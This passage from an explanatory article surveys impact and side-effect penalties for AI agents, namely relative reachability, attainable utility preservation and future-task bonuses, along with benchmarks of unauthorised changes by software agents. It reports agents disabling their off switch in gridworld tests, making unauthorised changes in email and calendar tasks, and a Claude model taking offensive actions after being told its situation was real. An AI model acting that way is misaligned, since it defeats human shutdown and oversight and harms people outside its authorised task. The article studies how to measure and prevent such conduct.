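For a small calculation, keep only the two houses and ignore fires. At each step the agent can build the new house with bought timber or pull down one house, but nobody can rebuild the neighbour's. With γ = 0.9, the reachabilities are:

| State to reach | From ∅ | From b | From s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the neighbour's house stands | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
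| Both houses stand | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither house stands | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| Only the new house stands | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

For b, the losses are 0.1 in the first row and 0.09 in the third, so d = 0.19/4, or 0.0475. For s, the losses are 1 and 0.9, so d = 0.475, ten times as much. If γ is 1, only irreversible changes count, and the scores are 0 for b and 0.5 for s. Relative reachability counts every lost state, but a penalty on lost empowerment misses a harm if the agent gains as many reachable states as it loses.

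The measure also passes the brick test. A thousand bricks that stand or fall together still give only four states, so the scores stay the same.

It also removes the reward for locking the family out. An agent that keeps the key can let the family in at any time, so with γ = 1 both b and l score 0. But the measure counts only the agent's options, so it doesn't penalize the agent for leaving the family unable to let itself in.

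### Attainable goals and future tasks

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions R₁, …, Rₙ. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The penalty in their attainable utility preservation is

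Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

The agent maximises R − λ × Penalty/Scale, where R is the task reward, λ plays the same role as μ, and Scale is usually the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅). Dividing by Scale keeps the result the same if the designer multiplies all the auxiliary rewards by 1,000.

The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses because Turner and colleagues had shutdown in mind. If the agent will be switched off unless it intervenes, disabling the switch greatly increases what it can achieve compared with doing nothing. A penalty on losses alone would let it disable the switch. If we apply the idea to the states in the last table, with one goal for reaching each state and no scaling, the average change is 0.095 for b and 0.52 for s.

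*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* starts from a reason to care about side effects, which is that people may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. The agent's bonus, mentioned earlier, depends on how well it could do a later task i, drawn with probability F(i):

bonus = β D Σᵢ F(i) Vᵢ.

β sets the weight given to later tasks, and D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. Each later task is to reach a particular state. Without a baseline, Vᵢ is the expected value of γ raised to the number of steps needed to reach that state. With a baseline, the agent gets credit only once both it and a hypothetical copy that did nothing during the current task have reached the state, so the slower of the two determines Vᵢ.

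In a deterministic world, Vᵢ is the smaller of the two reachabilities. In the house example, with all four tasks equally likely, the average Vᵢ is 0.9025 after ∅, 0.855 after b and 0.4275 after s. The averages after b and s are therefore 0.0475 and 0.475 lower than after ∅, and these differences equal the relative reachability penalties. The two methods provably create the same incentives in deterministic worlds.

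### What the agents did

The first experiments used tiny gridworlds. In one, a box blocks the way to the goal. On the quickest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck. On a longer route, the agent pushes it to one side and can still move it afterward. Both routes make the exact starting state unreachable. The simple unreachability penalty therefore failed with all three baselines that Krakovna and colleagues tried, while relative reachability and attainable utility almost always led the agent to take the longer route.

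Turner and colleagues tested an agent in five worlds, each with one action it had to avoid: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, or stopping a pallet on its way to someone.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
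| Attainable utility, full version | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Same, without predicted futures | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Same, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Same, inaction from the start | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Same, penalising losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |

The comparison with relative reachability is less one-sided than it looks, because Turner and colleagues expected that method to pass all five tests if it used their baseline and penalized gains as well as losses. In the comparison, it used a baseline of inaction from the start and penalized only losses.

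The fourth row fails because the agent could still disable the switch one step later, so disabling it now appears to gain only one step of activity, and the penalty for the goal of staying on is 1. Comparing it with actually being shut down would give a penalty of 250 at the paper's discount rate.

The researchers drew the auxiliary rewards at random, giving each state a number between 0 and 1. Five of these random rewards were enough for the agent to avoid the side effect. If most goals were unrelated, the researchers would have needed an enormous number of them before one happened to resemble avoiding the side effect. They took the small number needed as evidence that an action that damages the agent's ability to pursue one goal usually damages its ability to pursue many others.

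In 2020 Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli moved their experiments to SafeLife, where patterns of living cells evolve on a grid with billions of possible states. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* reports that a single auxiliary reward was enough. The reward came from an encoder, a network trained to compress the agent's view of the grid into one number. On four tasks, the agent caused about 28, 75, 63 and 39 per cent of the side effects that an ordinary agent caused. On the last task, where new cells appeared at random, it also earned 11 per cent more reward.

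In two of the three static tasks, a simple penalty on cells that differed from the start did better than attainable utility on side effects, but earned less reward. In the changing task, the agent with that penalty wandered and usually earned nothing. These results support measuring ability in environments that change on their own, but not in all environments.

The future-task experiments counted side effects per episode. The vase and box worlds each had one possible side effect. The other two environments were puzzles in which the agent could get boxes stuck while collecting coins.

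| Bonus | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For future tasks, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | ran out of memory |
| For future tasks, estimated by a neural network | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Collecting a coin is irreversible, so the agent in the second row lost its bonus when it collected the first coin and had no further reason to be careful with the boxes. The network version scales better but still got about one box stuck per episode in the largest puzzle.

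### Choosing tasks instead of variables

These measures pass the brick test, but other changes of description still alter their scores. Suppose the street has a lamp with 250 brightness settings, which the agent can adjust at any time. Adding the lamp to the four-state example raises the number of states to 1,000. Relative reachability with γ = 1 still gives 0.5 for s, because the agent can no longer reach 500 of those states.

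Attainable utility with random rewards doesn't behave as well. Suppose the value of a goal is the reward of the best state that the agent can eventually reach. The best of n random numbers between 0 and 1 averages n/(n + 1). Without the lamp, s reduces the best reachable reward from 4/5 to 2/3, a loss of 0.13. With the lamp, it falls from 1,000/1,001 to 500/501, a loss of 0.001. The lamp exists whether or not the model includes it, but including it makes the measured impact of the demolition about 130 times smaller, because for almost any random goal the agent can still reach a nearly perfect state.

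Relative reachability has a different weakness. If a room has 100 vases that the agent can break but not mend, breaking the first puts half of all states out of reach. Each further break removes half of the states that remain, so the total penalty for k vases is 1 − 1/2ᵏ. After ten vases the penalty is 0.999, and the other ninety add less than 0.001 between them. The measure distinguishes one broken vase from a hundred, as intended, but it barely distinguishes ten from a hundred. A designer could fix this by using 100 tasks, one for each vase, so that each broken vase adds 0.01, but that amounts to writing a list of vases.

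Very fine descriptions also cause problems. If a state specifies the position of every air molecule, the agent can't reliably reach any chosen state, whatever it has done. All the reachabilities are then close to zero, so the penalty is close to zero even if the agent demolishes a house.

The experiments also show that the choice of goals matters. In SafeLife, replacing the trained encoder with a random projection of the image gave little or no reduction in side effects on two tasks, though it nearly halved them in the changing one. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards didn't bring the improvement that the researchers had expected from the gridworld results. To score side effects, they used the earth mover's distance between the actual pattern of green cells and the pattern that would have evolved without the agent. This score compares states, which the measure being tested avoids doing,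 and it uses variables that SafeLife's designers had picked.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people value being able to reach them, and learning the weights from human feedback. Calculating the reachability of every state from every other is feasible only in gridworlds, so a practical version needs to use a selection of representative states. Lindner and colleagues conclude that attainable utility and the future-task bonus still depend on someone specifying the tasks. Overman and Bayati (2026) make this choice explicit in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, which keeps the form of Turner's penalty but replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from chosen evaluators, such as smaller language models.

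### Software agents and what lies off the list

Designers can list what is in a software agent's environment far more completely than they can list what is in a town. A test system contains a definite set of files, messages, calendar entries and permissions. If only the agent acts in it, doing nothing would leave the starting state unchanged, so the choice of baseline matters much less.

*Agent-Diff* (2026) tests agents on 224 tasks in copies of office services such as Slack and Google Calendar. It compares snapshots of the whole environment taken before and after each task. The agent succeeds if the expected change is there. Because the comparison covers everything in the copy, it also reveals edits or deletions of unrelated items.

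*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) applies the same idea to database damage. The comparison covers the data, user roles, access rights and settings, and the agent's own account never counts as evidence. Before the run, the researchers deliberately damaged each type of database to check that the comparison would detect the damage. Their main outcome is whether marked records that the task gave no reason to change are still lost after an attempt to recover them. This combines a state comparison with a test of reachability, since damage that the database's recovery tools can undo doesn't count. The researchers also planned to measure whether agents leaked protected records in their output, but did not implement this. A leak would be hard to find by comparing databases, because copying a record leaves it unchanged.

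Comparing only the final state with the user's goal misses other harm. Suppose a user asks an agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, and Alice has sent two with that subject. An agent that guesses may satisfy a check on the final state, although it didn't know which email the user meant. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) therefore specifies which changes the user has authorised in each of 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. The researchers then compare this set with the log of changes that the agent made:

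collateral damage = changes made − changes authorised.

They tested eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken. The agent made an unauthorised change in 15.2 per cent of the 2,211 runs, and about half of those runs affected someone outside the workspace. Among runs that achieved the goal, the rate was 12.8 per cent. Much of this comes from ambiguous requests, where the rules count any change made before a clarifying question as a violation. Without those tasks, 4.1 per cent of successful runs still included an unauthorised change. The rates for individual models ranged from 5.5 to 25.9 per cent and had little relation to how often the models completed the task.

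The brick problem doesn't arise here, because the researchers fix the list in advance and check only whether the agent left the authorised set, not how far outside it the agent went. The drawback is that a stray comment on a ticket counts the same as cancelling a whole series of meetings. The researchers say explicitly that they measure breaches of authorisation, not the severity of the harm.

Such a list covers only the test system, but agents can act outside it. In September 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an assessment of incidents in cybersecurity exercises. Its researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the model, Claude Mythos 5, was not in a simulation. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still took offensive actions. Anthropic found that the models kept trying to solve their assigned exercises, except in some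 cases where they tried to stop the task altogether. A record of progress on the exercise would therefore not have revealed the problem. Comparing the test system before and after a task also cannot reveal harm to systems outside it.

Designers could instead cut off the agent's access to the internet during tests. This removes the causal arrows from the agent's actions to everything outside the test, so the list of variables no longer has to cover the rest of the world.
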